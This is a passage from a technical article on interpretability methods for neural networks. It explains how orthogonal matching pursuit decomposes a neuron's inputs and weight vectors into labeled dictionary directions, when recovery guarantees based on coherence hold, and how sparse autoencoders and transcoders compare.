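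Experiments on language models had similar results, though they approximated a layer's output or shared activations, and measured effects on the whole model instead of on one unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares two ways to approximate the output of an MLP layer (the layer of a transformer that contains its neurons): a transcoder, and the layer's own neurons with all but the most active set to zero. Even with a trained linear correction, the pruned neurons had a much larger reconstruction error than the transcoder, but replacing the layer with them changed the model's predictions less. Extra correction terms lowered the reconstruction error further without improving the predictions.

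*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. Across 1,800 data points for each of three behaviors, the rank correlation between an SAE's reconstruction error and errors in the predicted effect of its features was between −0.11 and 0.03. Better reconstruction therefore barely indicated better prediction of behavior, probably because later parts of the network depend strongly on some directions and hardly at all on others, whereas reconstruction error weights all directions equally.

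The simplest safeguard is to compute w·r and list it next to the contributions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this with transcoder features. For a given prompt, it builds a graph whose edges show how much each earlier feature adds to the pre-activation of a later one. The graph includes "error nodes" for everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so the incoming edges add up to the pre-activation exactly. In one representative graph, the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes, was 0.80. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also represents reconstruction errors as separate nodes. With OMP, including the error term takes one additional dot product per unit.

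### Who gets the credit

A second atom removes the remainder from the example but does not produce the right explanation. OMP gives x = 1.25·d₃ + 0.25·d₁, so "tomato" contributes 1.25 · 0 = 0 and "red" contributes 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2. The input was actually d₁ + d₂, where "red" contributes 0.8 and "round" contributes −0.6. The decomposition therefore makes the neuron appear to respond weakly to a little red, when in fact roundness mostly cancels a strong response to red.

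Running OMP on w avoids the mistake. The inner products of w with the atoms are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, so OMP selects d₁ first. The remainder is (0, −0.6), whose products are 0, −0.6 and −0.48, and OMP selects d₂. The result is exact:

w = 0.8·d₁ − 0.6·d₂.

On this input the neuron adds 0.8 for "red" and subtracts 0.6 for "round".

Decomposing w worked here because "tomato" happens to be perpendicular to w, and because "red" and "round" are perpendicular to each other, so the projections of x equal the true amounts. In general, it isn't safer than decomposing x. For a neuron with w = (1, 1), OMP would return 1.25·d₃ + 0.25·d₁, the same wrong answer it gave for x.

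The two decompositions are more closely related than they look. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the space spanned by a given set of chosen atoms. The least-squares approximation of x with those atoms is Px, and that of w is Pw. Since P is symmetric,

w·(Px) = (Pw)·x.

With the same atoms, both decompositions explain the same total amount of the response, but they can divide it very differently. If both must use "red" and "tomato", decomposing x assigns 0.2 to "red" and 0 to "tomato". Decomposing the reading vector gives w = 1.25·d₁ − 0.75·d₃. Since the projections of x onto these atoms are 1 and 1.4, "red" gets 1.25 and "tomato" gets −1.05, which also add up to 0.2.

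If the chosen atoms are perpendicular to each other, both methods assign atom i the same amount, (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·x). If the atoms overlap, a contribution depends partly on which vector was decomposed, so it is worth computing both divisions for the same atoms. Large terms of opposite sign that nearly cancel, such as 1.25 and −1.05, suggest that overlap is affecting the numbers.

### Fitting the response instead of the vector

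If w·r is the error that matters, it seems natural to choose the atoms that make w·r small. On one input this fails, because w·x is a single number. Any atom with w·dᵢ ≠ 0 reproduces it exactly with the coefficient

cᵢ = (w·x)/(w·dᵢ).

In the example, "red" with a coefficient of 0.25 fits the pre-activation perfectly, and so does "round" with a coefficient of −0.33. A dictionary of 15,000 words could give 15,000 perfect explanations, most of them naming things unrelated to the input. The atoms least related to the neuron would have the largest coefficients, since w·dᵢ is in the denominator.

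A better approach is to explain the responses of a whole layer at once. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the reading vectors of all neurons in the layer. One then looks for a few atoms that minimise

‖W(x − Dc)‖² = ‖Wr‖²,

which is the sum of (w·r)² over all neurons. To do this with ordinary OMP, one replaces x by Wx and each atom dᵢ by Wdᵢ, rescaled to unit length. No single neuron's error can exceed ‖Wr‖. When a layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, W normally loses no information, so the error is zero only if r is zero.

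For example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons with the reading vector (0.8, −0.6) and one with (0.6, 0.8). On the input (1, 1), their pre-activations are 0.2 and 1.4, and the squares over all 101 neurons add up to 5.96. The best fit with "tomato" alone leaves 67% of this sum unexplained, while the best fit with "red" alone leaves 26%. Layer-weighted OMP therefore starts with "red", although "tomato" approximates x far better. It gives "red" a coefficient of only 0.26, while red is present in the input at strength 1. The weighted error favors atoms that reproduce the layer's pre-activations, and these atoms can describe the input less accurately.

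The number of neurons also has to be much larger than the number of atoms. With only ten neurons, almost any ten atoms can reproduce all the pre-activations exactly, which is the same problem as with a single neuron. One could weight the error toward a small group of neurons of interest, but a smaller group constrains the choice of atoms less.

### Fitting the response over a dataset

Fitting one neuron over many inputs also supplies enough equations. On input xₙ, the regression's error is the difference between w·xₙ and the prediction a₁(d₁·xₙ) + a₂(d₂·xₙ) + …, which equals ρ·xₙ with ρ = w − a₁d₁ − a₂d₂ − …. Averaging the squares over N inputs gives

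(1/N) Σ (ρ·xₙ)² = ρᵀMρ, where M = (1/N) Σ xₙxₙᵀ.

M is the second-moment matrix of the activations. OMP on the reading vector reduces ρᵀρ, and the regression reduces ρᵀMρ. The regression therefore also decomposes w, but its measure of error gives more weight to directions along which the activations are large. If M is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two problems are identical.

To solve the regression with OMP, one factors M as LᵀL. Since ρᵀMρ = ‖Lρ‖², one can then run OMP on Lw with the atoms Ldᵢ, again rescaled to unit length.

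In *CoSpaDi*, Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025) derive the same transformation but use it to compress language models. They replace each weight matrix with a learned dictionary and a few coefficients per column, found with OMP, and estimate the second moments from 256 passages of 1,024 tokens. In a test on LLaMA-3.2-1B, they cut the storage for these matrices by 20%, once with the data weighting and once without. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.6 to 64 with the weighting and to about 330,000 without it. Average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 57.6% to 42.7% with the weighting and to 24.5% without it.

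The test is harder than explaining one unit because errors from all the compressed matrices accumulate, and the learned atoms have no labels. But it is good evidence that approximating weights without considering the data can badly distort what a network computes.

The weighting can also change which atom comes first. Suppose half of all inputs are red things, (1, 0), and the other half are very round things, (0, 2). The neuron with w = (0.8, −0.6) has pre-activations of 0.8 and −1.2. If only one atom is allowed, OMP on w selects "red", which has the larger weight, while the regression selects "round", because roundness accounts for more of the variation in the response. Both answers are reasonable, since OMP on w describes the neuron's weights and the regression describes its behavior on this dataset.

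Data weighting has a serious weakness when concepts occur together. If every input is equally red and round, so that x is always a multiple of (1, 1), "red" alone predicts the neuron perfectly with a coefficient of 0.2, as does "round" with the same coefficient and "tomato" with 0.14. All three one-atom explanations would fail on data where the two properties occur separately. No amount of the original data can show that the neuron responds positively to one property and negatively to the other, but the reading vector does.

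*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses a related regression that predicts a neuron's activation from scores for the presence of concepts in each input, instead of from projections of the neuron's input vector. The concepts don't need directions in the network's activation space, but a good prediction gives less information about the mechanism. The paper holds out 10% of the data for validation and 20% for testing to guard against concepts that fit the training inputs by chance. Its first-stage sparse regression became unstable when limited to only about five concepts per neuron.

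### Bias, averages and normalisation

The full pre-activation is w·x + b. The constant b belongs to no atom and should be listed separately, because it determines how large the sum of the contributions must be before the neuron fires. If the neuron in the example had b = −0.5 and a ReLU, the contributions would still add up to 0.2, but the pre-activation would be −0.3 and the output zero.

The average activation μ matters in a similar way. The previous section showed that centring x moves the term w·μ into the constant. When decomposing w, one can likewise write

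w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + a₁ d₁·(x − μ) + a₂ d₂·(x − μ) + … + ρ·(x − μ),

so that each term describes how this input differs from an average one.

In the regression, the equivalent of centring is to fit an intercept, which replaces M with the covariance matrix of the activations. Without an intercept, M equals the covariance plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean activation vector. A large mean therefore dominates M, and the fit uses its first atom to reproduce a constant, much as OMP does on uncentred activations. Makhov and colleagues use the uncentred version, which makes sense for compression because the compressed model has to reproduce the constant too. An explanation of why the response varies should include the intercept.

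Normalisation requires more care, since it sits between the residual stream and the unit. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean m of the coordinates of x, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g, and adds a learned vector β. The pre-activation is then

(w′·x)/s + b′,

where w′ is the vector with entries gᵢwᵢ, minus the mean of those entries, and b′ = b + w·β. The vector to decompose is w′, because this is what the unit reads from the stream. Subtracting the mean from the weights has the same effect as subtracting it from x. Gentile and colleagues apply these steps to the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder before they look for the directions that each head reads.

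Ignoring the gain can change an explanation. If the gain is (1, 2) and the normalisation omits the mean subtraction, as in many recent language models, the example neuron's effective input direction is (0.8, −1.2). Its dot product with "tomato" is then −0.48 instead of 0, so "tomato" lowers the neuron's response.

The factor 1/s is positive and applies equally to every atom. Gentile and colleagues leave it out because it does not affect the direction a head reads. But it differs between inputs and affects how the contributions compare with b′, so a decomposition of a particular pre-activation has to include it. Removing an atom from x also changes s, so contributions predict the effects of interventions imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues hold s at its original value, which keeps the sums exact. When they perturbed features, the linear version of the model predicted the direction of later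 effects much better than their size, and they suspect the fixed denominators are one reason.

Many current language models have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of x, each taken with its own reading vector, called up and gate. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, a strongly active gated neuron responds approximately to one direction, which is up + gate when the up reading is positive and up − gate when it is negative. They treat each gated neuron as two units, so OMP decomposes two vectors per neuron, each of which describes only strong activations of one sign.

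### Listing products instead of fitting

Much work on what units read takes the dot product of the reading vector with every candidate direction and lists the largest, without using sparse approximation. This is the same as the first step of OMP, before any atom has been subtracted.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built such a method for transcoder features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is its reading vector, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is

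(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

The first factor depends on the input, and the second depends only on weights. Their product has the same form as cᵢ(w·dᵢ), but here the coefficient is the amount that the earlier feature wrote, so it doesn't have to be inferred from x. If the transcoder is faithful to the original layer, this avoids the ambiguity between "red and round" and "mostly tomato". A dictionary of words has no record of such amounts, so the coefficients have to be fitted.

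The weight-only factor is useful by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Before anyone had looked at any text, the highest-scoring tokens, which included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", suggested that the feature fires on Polish and similar surnames.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the same product to SAE features at every depth. They counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a large share of features met these criteria in the earliest layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. In two Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, the share fell in the middle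 layers and rose again near the end. A dictionary of token embeddings thus seems suited to reading vectors in early layers, but much less so in middle layers. Liu and Deng also point out that switching a feature off is the wrong test of what it reads, because it tests what the feature writes.

The product w·dᵢ is the change in the pre-activation when x gains one unit of dᵢ, while the coefficient aᵢ in a joint fit is the amount of dᵢ in a combination that approximates w. If a neuron's weight vector points along "tomato", so that w = (0.6, 0.8), the products are 0.6 for "red", 0.8 for "round" and 1 for "tomato". All three are correct. OMP returns only "tomato", with a coefficient of 1, which is a shorter description of the same neuron but doesn't mean that redness has no effect, since making the input redder still raises the response. With a large vocabulary, the product list fills up with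 near-synonyms, and the directions scaled by their products do not add up to w.

The methods give the same result if all atoms are perpendicular. *COMPOT* (2026), another compression method, uses only such dictionaries and so needs no pursuit, but these dictionaries cannot contain features in superposition.

A further problem with products between weights, and with OMP on w, is that a unit can have a large product with a direction that never occurs when the unit is active. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such "interference weights" a central obstacle to explaining a model's behavior in general instead of on one example at a time. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model name a game. Many of the features that had the largest products with it had no clear connection to games. Multiplying each product by a measure of how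 often and how strongly the two features are active together made the list much easier to interpret.

This correction resembles the step from decomposing w to fitting the response over a dataset, and it has a similar drawback. Some extremely small products moved to the top of the list because of the activity statistics alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected values can differ considerably from the original weights and depend on the dataset, which limits how reliably they describe the weights.

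Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how much such connections matter in a trained one-layer transformer. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights connected it to sensible continuations. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking weights by their estimated effect on the output worked better than ranking them by size, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3.

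In one example, a transcoder feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of program code. Its largest positive input weights are for positions in the text, while its weight for the newline token is small. Position information also reaches the feature through the attention layer, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a nearly constant value and the feature isn't the position detector that its weights suggest. It responds to newlines and not to other whitespace because the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights, which cancel the input that attention supplies in program code. If a sparse fit to the feature's reading vector included the position directions, they would be among its largest terms, even though together with the attention input they barely change the feature's response.

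## When the chosen features are the ones present

A decomposition can reproduce a vector perfectly and still use the wrong atoms, as "mostly tomato, and a little red" did for the red balloon. Suppose that x is a weighted sum of k atoms from the dictionary, which form its true support. Whether OMP is guaranteed to return exactly those atoms depends mainly on how much the atoms overlap. The results below apply to both input activations and reading vectors, although a reading vector may not be a sum of a few labeled directions.

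### Coherence and the exact recovery condition

The simplest measure of overlap is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if the dictionary contains the same direction twice. In the example with "red" (1, 0), "round" (0, 1) and "tomato" (0.6, 0.8), μ is 0.8, the cosine between "round" and "tomato".

Because μ depends only on the worst pair, Tropp also defines the cumulative coherence μ₁(m), which others call the Babel function. It is the largest value that the sum

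|ψ·d₁| + |ψ·d₂| + … + |ψ·dₘ|

can take for any atom ψ and any m other atoms. In the example μ₁(1) is 0.8, the same as μ, and μ₁(2) is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, because "tomato" overlaps with both other atoms. Tropp compares the atoms to languages: it is easier to tell Russian from English than from Ukrainian.

Tropp's exact recovery condition applies to one particular support. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the k true atoms, and let ψ be any other atom in the dictionary. The least-squares coefficients for approximating ψ with the true atoms are b = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀψ. The condition is

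|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ| < 1 for every atom ψ outside the support.

If it holds, OMP finds the k true atoms in k steps, whatever their coefficients in x. The proof is short. As long as OMP has chosen only true atoms, the remainder r is a combination of true atoms, so only the part of ψ that true atoms can reproduce affects its product with r:

ψ·r = b₁(d₁·r) + … + bₖ(dₖ·r).

Let M be the largest |dᵢ·r| among the true atoms. Then |ψ·r| is at most (|b₁| + … + |bₖ|)M, which is less than M, so OMP selects a true atom. The same argument applies to the next step.

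For the balloon, the true atoms are "red" and "round". They are perpendicular, so the coefficients for "tomato" are 0.6 and 0.8. Their sum is 1.4, which is above the limit of 1, so the guarantee fails. OMP still finds the right atoms for some mixtures of the two. For p·d₁ + q·d₂ with positive p and q, it starts with "tomato" only if q is between p/2 and 3p. It therefore finds the right atoms for (1, 0.4), which is something very red and slightly round. Tropp proved more generally that if all combinations of k atoms are unique and the condition fails for some support, OMP gets some combinations of those atoms wrong, though not necessarily all.

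Nobody knows the true support beforehand, so it is useful to have a condition that covers every support of size k. Tropp derives one from the coherence:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The bound follows from writing the remainder as a combination of the true atoms, with c the largest coefficient in absolute value. The product of the atom that has this coefficient with the remainder is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other k − 1 true atoms can cancel at most μc. An atom outside the support overlaps with k true atoms, so its product with the remainder is at most kμc. The algorithm therefore selects a true atom if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to the bound. Using the Babel function instead gives the weaker requirement μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. Basis pursuit has the same guarantees.

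In the example, ½(1 + 1/0.8) is 1.125, so OMP is guaranteed to succeed only on multiples of a single atom. No better bound that depends only on μ is possible, because Tropp gives a family of dictionaries for which the exact recovery condition fails as soon as k reaches the bound.

### What the guarantee covers at realistic size

A dictionary for a language model might have 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) shows that for p random directions in n dimensions, the largest cosine μ between any two approaches 2√(ln p / n), which is about 0.10 here. With random atoms, the guarantee therefore covers five atoms. No arrangement of this many directions can raise that above 33, because a lower bound that Tropp quotes puts μ at 0.015 or more.

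The coherence bound is far weaker for labeled dictionaries. If even one pair of atoms has a cosine of ⅓ or more, the bound covers only one-atom explanations, and pairs such as "dog" and "dogs" very likely exceed ⅓. It would cover ten-atom explanations only if every pair in the dictionary had a cosine below 1/19, or about 0.05.

The Babel condition can cover more atoms than the coherence bound when only a few pairs overlap strongly. Suppose each atom has a cosine of 0.4 with one other atom and at most 0.01 with the rest. The coherence bound still covers only one atom, but the Babel condition covers 11. The Babel condition stops helping once any pair's cosine reaches 0.5, because μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) is then at least 1 for any k above one.

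Researchers still use the classical guarantee to reason about SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) analyses OMP on a trained SAE's dictionary and assumes μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is the coherence bound rearranged. For 20 active features, this requires μ below 0.026. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique recovery.

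Recovery can still partly succeed above the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) trained networks to recover a known dictionary of ten wave patterns, which is harder than finding coefficients for a fixed dictionary. The coherence between different patterns was 0.31, which puts the threshold at about 2.1 active coefficients. Below the threshold, the learned patterns had an average cosine of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones. At about five active coefficients, it was 0.56.

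One can also apply the exact recovery condition after a run by computing |b₁| + … + |bₖ| for every atom outside the support OMP returned and listing the atoms with the largest sums. OMP chose "tomato" and "red" for the balloon, and the sum for "round" is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, so "round" is a serious alternative. If every sum is below 1 and the remainder is zero, the decomposition is the unique sparsest one. If the remainder is nonzero, the sums only indicate which atoms could easily be confused with the chosen ones.

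### Typical cases are easier

The coherence bound has to hold for the least favorable combination of atoms and coefficients, so it is pessimistic about ordinary ones. Tropp and Gilbert (2007), in *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved a typical-case theorem for random dictionaries. Fix k nonzero coefficients, then draw N atoms with independent Gaussian entries in n dimensions. If

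n ≥ C·k·ln(N/δ),

OMP recovers the true support with probability above 1 − 2δ, for any δ below 0.36. The constant C is at most 20 and can be reduced to about 4 for large k. The required number of dimensions grows in proportion to k, whereas under the coherence bound it grows roughly as k².

The improvement comes from the wrong atoms being independent of the remainder. While OMP is choosing correctly, the remainder r depends only on the true atoms, so every other atom is a random direction relative to it. The largest inner product between r and N such atoms is typically about √(2 ln N / n) ‖r‖. At least one true atom usually has an inner product of ‖r‖/(2√k) or more, so OMP chooses a true atom if n is large enough compared with k ln N.

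For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions and a success rate of 99%, the theorem with C = 20 covers combinations of up to 12 atoms. Tropp and Gilbert's experiments suggest that the real limit is much higher. In 1,000 trials per setting, with all nonzero coefficients equal to 1 and dictionaries of 256 or 1,024 atoms, OMP reached 99% recovery at roughly n = 2k ln N. If the same relation holds at the larger size, OMP could recover about 185 atoms, compared with the five that coherence guarantees.

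The theorem assumes that the dictionary is drawn independently of the vector. Any single random dictionary very probably has some combinations of k atoms that OMP gets wrong. These are rare if supports are arbitrary, but supports in a network are not arbitrary. An image of a dog probably also involves "fur", "leash" and "grass", and a word dictionary contains many neighbors of each. The combinations that OMP gets wrong may therefore be among the most common ones.

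*Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation* (Schnass, 2018) keeps the dictionary fixed and makes the signs of the coefficients random. If each coefficient is at most α times the previous one, with α below 1, OMP succeeds with high probability as long as kμ² log N is below a constant times 1 − α. Unequal coefficients help because OMP then tends to take the large ones first, so fewer wrong choices are possible. This matches the balloon example, where OMP worked with coefficients (1, 0.4) but not with (1, 1).

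Schnass tested this with 1,000 random codes per setting in 128 dimensions. OMP did better than basis pursuit when the coefficients decayed and worse when they were equal. The theorem adds little at the larger size. With μ at 0.1 and 65,536 atoms in the dictionary, its scaling allows about 9(1 − α) atoms in a code if the constant is 1. This exceeds the coherence guarantee of five atoms only if α is below about 0.44, which means each coefficient is less than half the previous one.

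### Vectors that are only roughly sparse

A real activation is never an exact sum of a few atoms. Chi and Calderbank (2012), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, show that OMP can still recover the support from noisy data for suitable fixed dictionaries if the weakest true atom is strong enough relative to the noise. In Schnass's simulations, when the coefficients decayed quickly, OMP found the atoms above the noise level and missed the rest. So the weakest atoms in a decomposition are the least reliable.

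For arbitrary vectors, Tropp bounds the error instead of guaranteeing the support. If μ₁(k) is at most ⅓, OMP's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. For the random dictionary above, coherence alone ensures that this condition holds for three atoms, where the factor is 4.4.

Tropp also points out that the best k-atom approximation is a discontinuous function of the vector. With one atom allowed, the best label in the example is "red" for (1, 0.49) and "tomato" for (1, 0.51). If two nearly identical inputs get different explanations, they may be close to such a boundary. It therefore makes sense to rerun OMP on slightly perturbed copies of x and count how often it selects each atom.

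### Near-synonyms

If the dictionary contains "dog", "dogs" and "puppy", OMP usually selects only the one closest to the vector, even if the margin is small. This keeps near-duplicates out of the list, but noise can determine which of the three is selected.

Occasionally two synonyms appear together with opposite signs. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "puppy" is (0.95, 0.31), and the vector is "dog" plus a small error, (1, −0.1). If both atoms enter the support, the fit is 1.30 "dog" minus 0.32 "puppy". The error of 0.1 produces a "puppy" coefficient more than three times as large, which a reader could take for evidence of an adult dog. OMP adds "puppy" only if no other atom has a product above 0.03 with the remainder. IP-OMP is more prone to this mistake because its division raises the score of "puppy" to 0.1.

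Resampling the dictionary shows whether similar atoms can replace one another. One runs OMP perhaps 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the atoms. When "dog" is missing, "dogs" or "puppy" replaces it and the error barely changes. The evidence then supports the group but not a particular member, so the explanation should report the group. Merging near-duplicates beforehand, as SpLiCE does, avoids some of these cases.

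Trusting groups has some theoretical support. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a result that plain matching pursuit can recover the active components of a highly coherent dictionary if the strong correlations stay within small groups. They also built an SAE around matching pursuit and trained it on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and 10 selections per image. Measured by the Babel function, its dictionary was more coherent than those of four standard SAEs, but the atoms it selected for each image were less coherent. Subtracting each atom before choosing the next therefore seems to avoid redundant choices. The experiment can't show whether the chosen atoms were the right ones, because the digit images have no known features to compare them with.

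### A general concept beside its special cases

A dictionary may contain "animal" as well as "dog", "cat" and "horse". Suppose each species feature is an equal mix of "animal" and a direction specific to that species, giving it a cosine of 0.71 with "animal", and that the species-specific directions are perpendicular to each other. For an input with one dog and one cat, OMP finds both. For an input with a dog, a cat and a horse, OMP starts with "animal", because its dot product with the input vector is 2.12, while that of each species is 2. The exact recovery condition predicts both outcomes, since the sum for "animal" is 0.94 with two species and 1.06 with three.

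OMP then adds the species one at a time, and the coefficient of "animal" falls from 2.12 to 1.41, 0.71 and 0. After four steps, the result is correct, though it still lists "animal" with a coefficient of 0. Stopping after three steps gives 0.71 "animal", 1 "dog" and 1 "cat", and leaves out "horse". A first coefficient that keeps shrinking as OMP adds features is therefore a warning sign.

The best check is to remove the first choice and run OMP again. If the new answer is shorter or better, the greedy choice was a mistake. Without "animal", three steps reproduce the vector exactly, while the original three-step answer leaves 8% of the squared length unexplained. Comparing OMP with basis pursuit also works here, because the four atoms are linearly independent and basis pursuit returns the only exact combination. Comparing it with IP-OMP doesn't help, because IP-OMP always makes the same first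 choice as OMP.

On other problems IP-OMP can help. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares*, show that some dictionaries contain supports that OMP never recovers, whatever the coefficients. The same can happen with basis pursuit but not with orthogonal least squares, which uses the same rule as IP-OMP. (Trained SAEs have a related problem called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.)

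### An atom that equals a blend of two others

In the balloon example, "tomato" is an exact combination of "red" and "round". In this case, orthogonal matching pursuit typically returns one large coefficient that explains nearly everything, followed by small corrections with odd labels.

Such blends can be hard to spot from pairwise cosines. If an atom is an equal blend of 16 perpendicular atoms, its cosine with each is only 0.25, but the sum in the exact recovery condition is 4. The Babel function can reveal such blends because it adds the absolute cosines.

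OMP, the lasso and basis pursuit all prefer "tomato" in the example, so comparing solvers doesn't reveal the blend. Neither their agreement nor a zero remainder is evidence that "tomato" is right. Tropp and Gilbert prove that for a random Gaussian dictionary with n ≥ 2k, a zero remainder after k steps guarantees that the support is right, since 2k random atoms are linearly independent. This argument fails for a dictionary containing a blend, because "red", "round" and "tomato" are linearly dependent in any number of dimensions.

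Removing the first choice, "tomato", does help. OMP then returns 1 "red" and 1 "round", which has two atoms and no error, just like the original answer. The vector alone is not enough to choose between two such explanations. We can choose by using a second vector that contains the same concepts in other proportions, as in simultaneous OMP, or separate knowledge of the input.

No method works in the extreme case where the features cancel completely. The three colour directions at 120 degrees, described earlier, cancel when all three are equally strong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this input cannot be distinguished from an empty one, so every decoder must fail on one of the two. It also cautions that the limits of a coherence-based proof do not apply to every recovery method.

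### A feature missing from the dictionary

OMP can only select atoms in its dictionary. If a feature is present in the vector but missing from the dictionary, OMP represents it with several related atoms. Suppose the vector is a missing feature of unit length that has a cosine of 0.5 with each of several atoms, and the atoms have cosines of 0.25 with each other. The first atom gets a coefficient of 0.5 and explains 25% of the squared length. With three atoms, the coefficients are 0.33 each and together the atoms explain 50%. With nine, the coefficients are 0.17 each and the atoms explain 75%. If the dictionary contained the feature, a single atom would explain the whole vector.

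A missing feature tends to produce many small coefficients on atoms with loosely related labels, and an error that falls slowly. If the dictionary has no related atoms, most of the feature stays in the remainder. Under resampling, the atoms that replace each other share only a vague theme, unlike synonyms. If the remainders from many inputs point in similar directions, the dictionary probably lacks something that these inputs share.

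A missing atom can go unnoticed when related atoms cover its direction well. If "tomato" is missing but "red" and "round" are available, OMP writes the tomato direction exactly as 0.6 "red" and 0.8 "round". It is then impossible to tell from the error, or by switching solvers, that the network has a dedicated direction for tomatoes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, observed something similar in trained SAEs. They trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs from ten classes, with and without one of the classes, a fish called the tench. They looked for neurons of the SAE (its features) that are all active on tench pictures and not all active on others, and measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. When the training data included tench, a single neuron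 of one SAE type reached 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of neurons still reached 0.80. For the other SAE type, the score without tench was 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61. Features learned from other classes could thus partly replace the missing one.

### Planting a known code

The most direct test is to run OMP on vectors whose support is known. To build such a vector, one picks k atoms from the actual dictionary, gives them coefficients like those in real decompositions, and adds noise. One then runs OMP and counts how many of the k atoms it selects. This measures recovery for the dictionary in use, so no bound is needed.

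Supports copied from real decompositions make a better test than random ones, which are too easy because they rarely contain related concepts. Real remainders also make more realistic noise than random numbers do. Planting an atom and then deleting it from the dictionary before running OMP shows what a missing feature looks like. A test with a planted code assumes that activations are sums of these atoms, so it cannot show whether real activations are.

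*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used planted codes to test SAEs, which must also learn the dictionary. Each vector combined 16 of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, and every atom contained an adjustable share of one common direction. All methods did well when the atoms were independent. When the expected coherence was set to 0.9, standard SAEs became severely unstable, and even a variant designed for this problem left about 41% of its features unused. Text embeddings also share a common component, so subtracting their average before running OMP should affect recovery too.

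### Greedy and exhaustive selection

On small problems, one can try every subset and measure how much worse the greedy choice is than the best one. Zhang and colleagues did this for a related task, choosing the SAE neurons whose joint activity best matches a labeled concept. They used two synthetic datasets of two-dimensional clusters, one with 8 separate clusters and the other with 12 partly overlapping ones. They compared matching pursuit, forward selection, exhaustive search, and a ranking that scores each neuron alone and takes the best few.

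The ranking reached nearly the same best F1 score as exhaustive search but needed more neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is a near-optimal heuristic and use it in their main experiments. On image and text embeddings, where they did not run exhaustive search, no method was best throughout. The ranking needed the fewest neurons for one SAE type, and sparse logistic regression needed the fewest for the other.

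The study supports using a method that takes little compute if the aim is a good score. It gives weaker support for interpreting the selected neurons, because two sets of different sizes had almost the same score. Its task is also to find neurons that are active together on a set of examples, which differs from OMP's task of finding directions that add up to a vector.

### Nearly orthogonal features

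Another approach is to reduce the overlap between features. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 features in the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B and added a penalty on the squared cosines between features. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so features do not become nearly orthogonal by themselves. Stronger penalties steadily reduced overlap, while the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed about the same. They also made features easier to change separately. When the researchers replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the model was more likely to change the name and still solve the problem if the penalty had been stronger.

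The penalty lowers the average overlap, but the coherence guarantee depends on the largest cosine, μ, which a few pairs can keep high. Miller and colleagues allow 20 active features per token, so the guarantee would require μ to be below 0.026, close to the minimum of about 0.020 possible for 65,536 directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. They also fine-tuned the language model around the new SAE, so the features describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

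*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead restricts the dictionary's structure and proves that, under certain assumptions, the dictionary's Babel function is small enough for Tropp's guarantee to hold. Neither method works for a dictionary of words or stored activations, because moving an atom away from its neighbors also moves it away from the direction its label describes.

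## Naming what neurons and attention heads read and write

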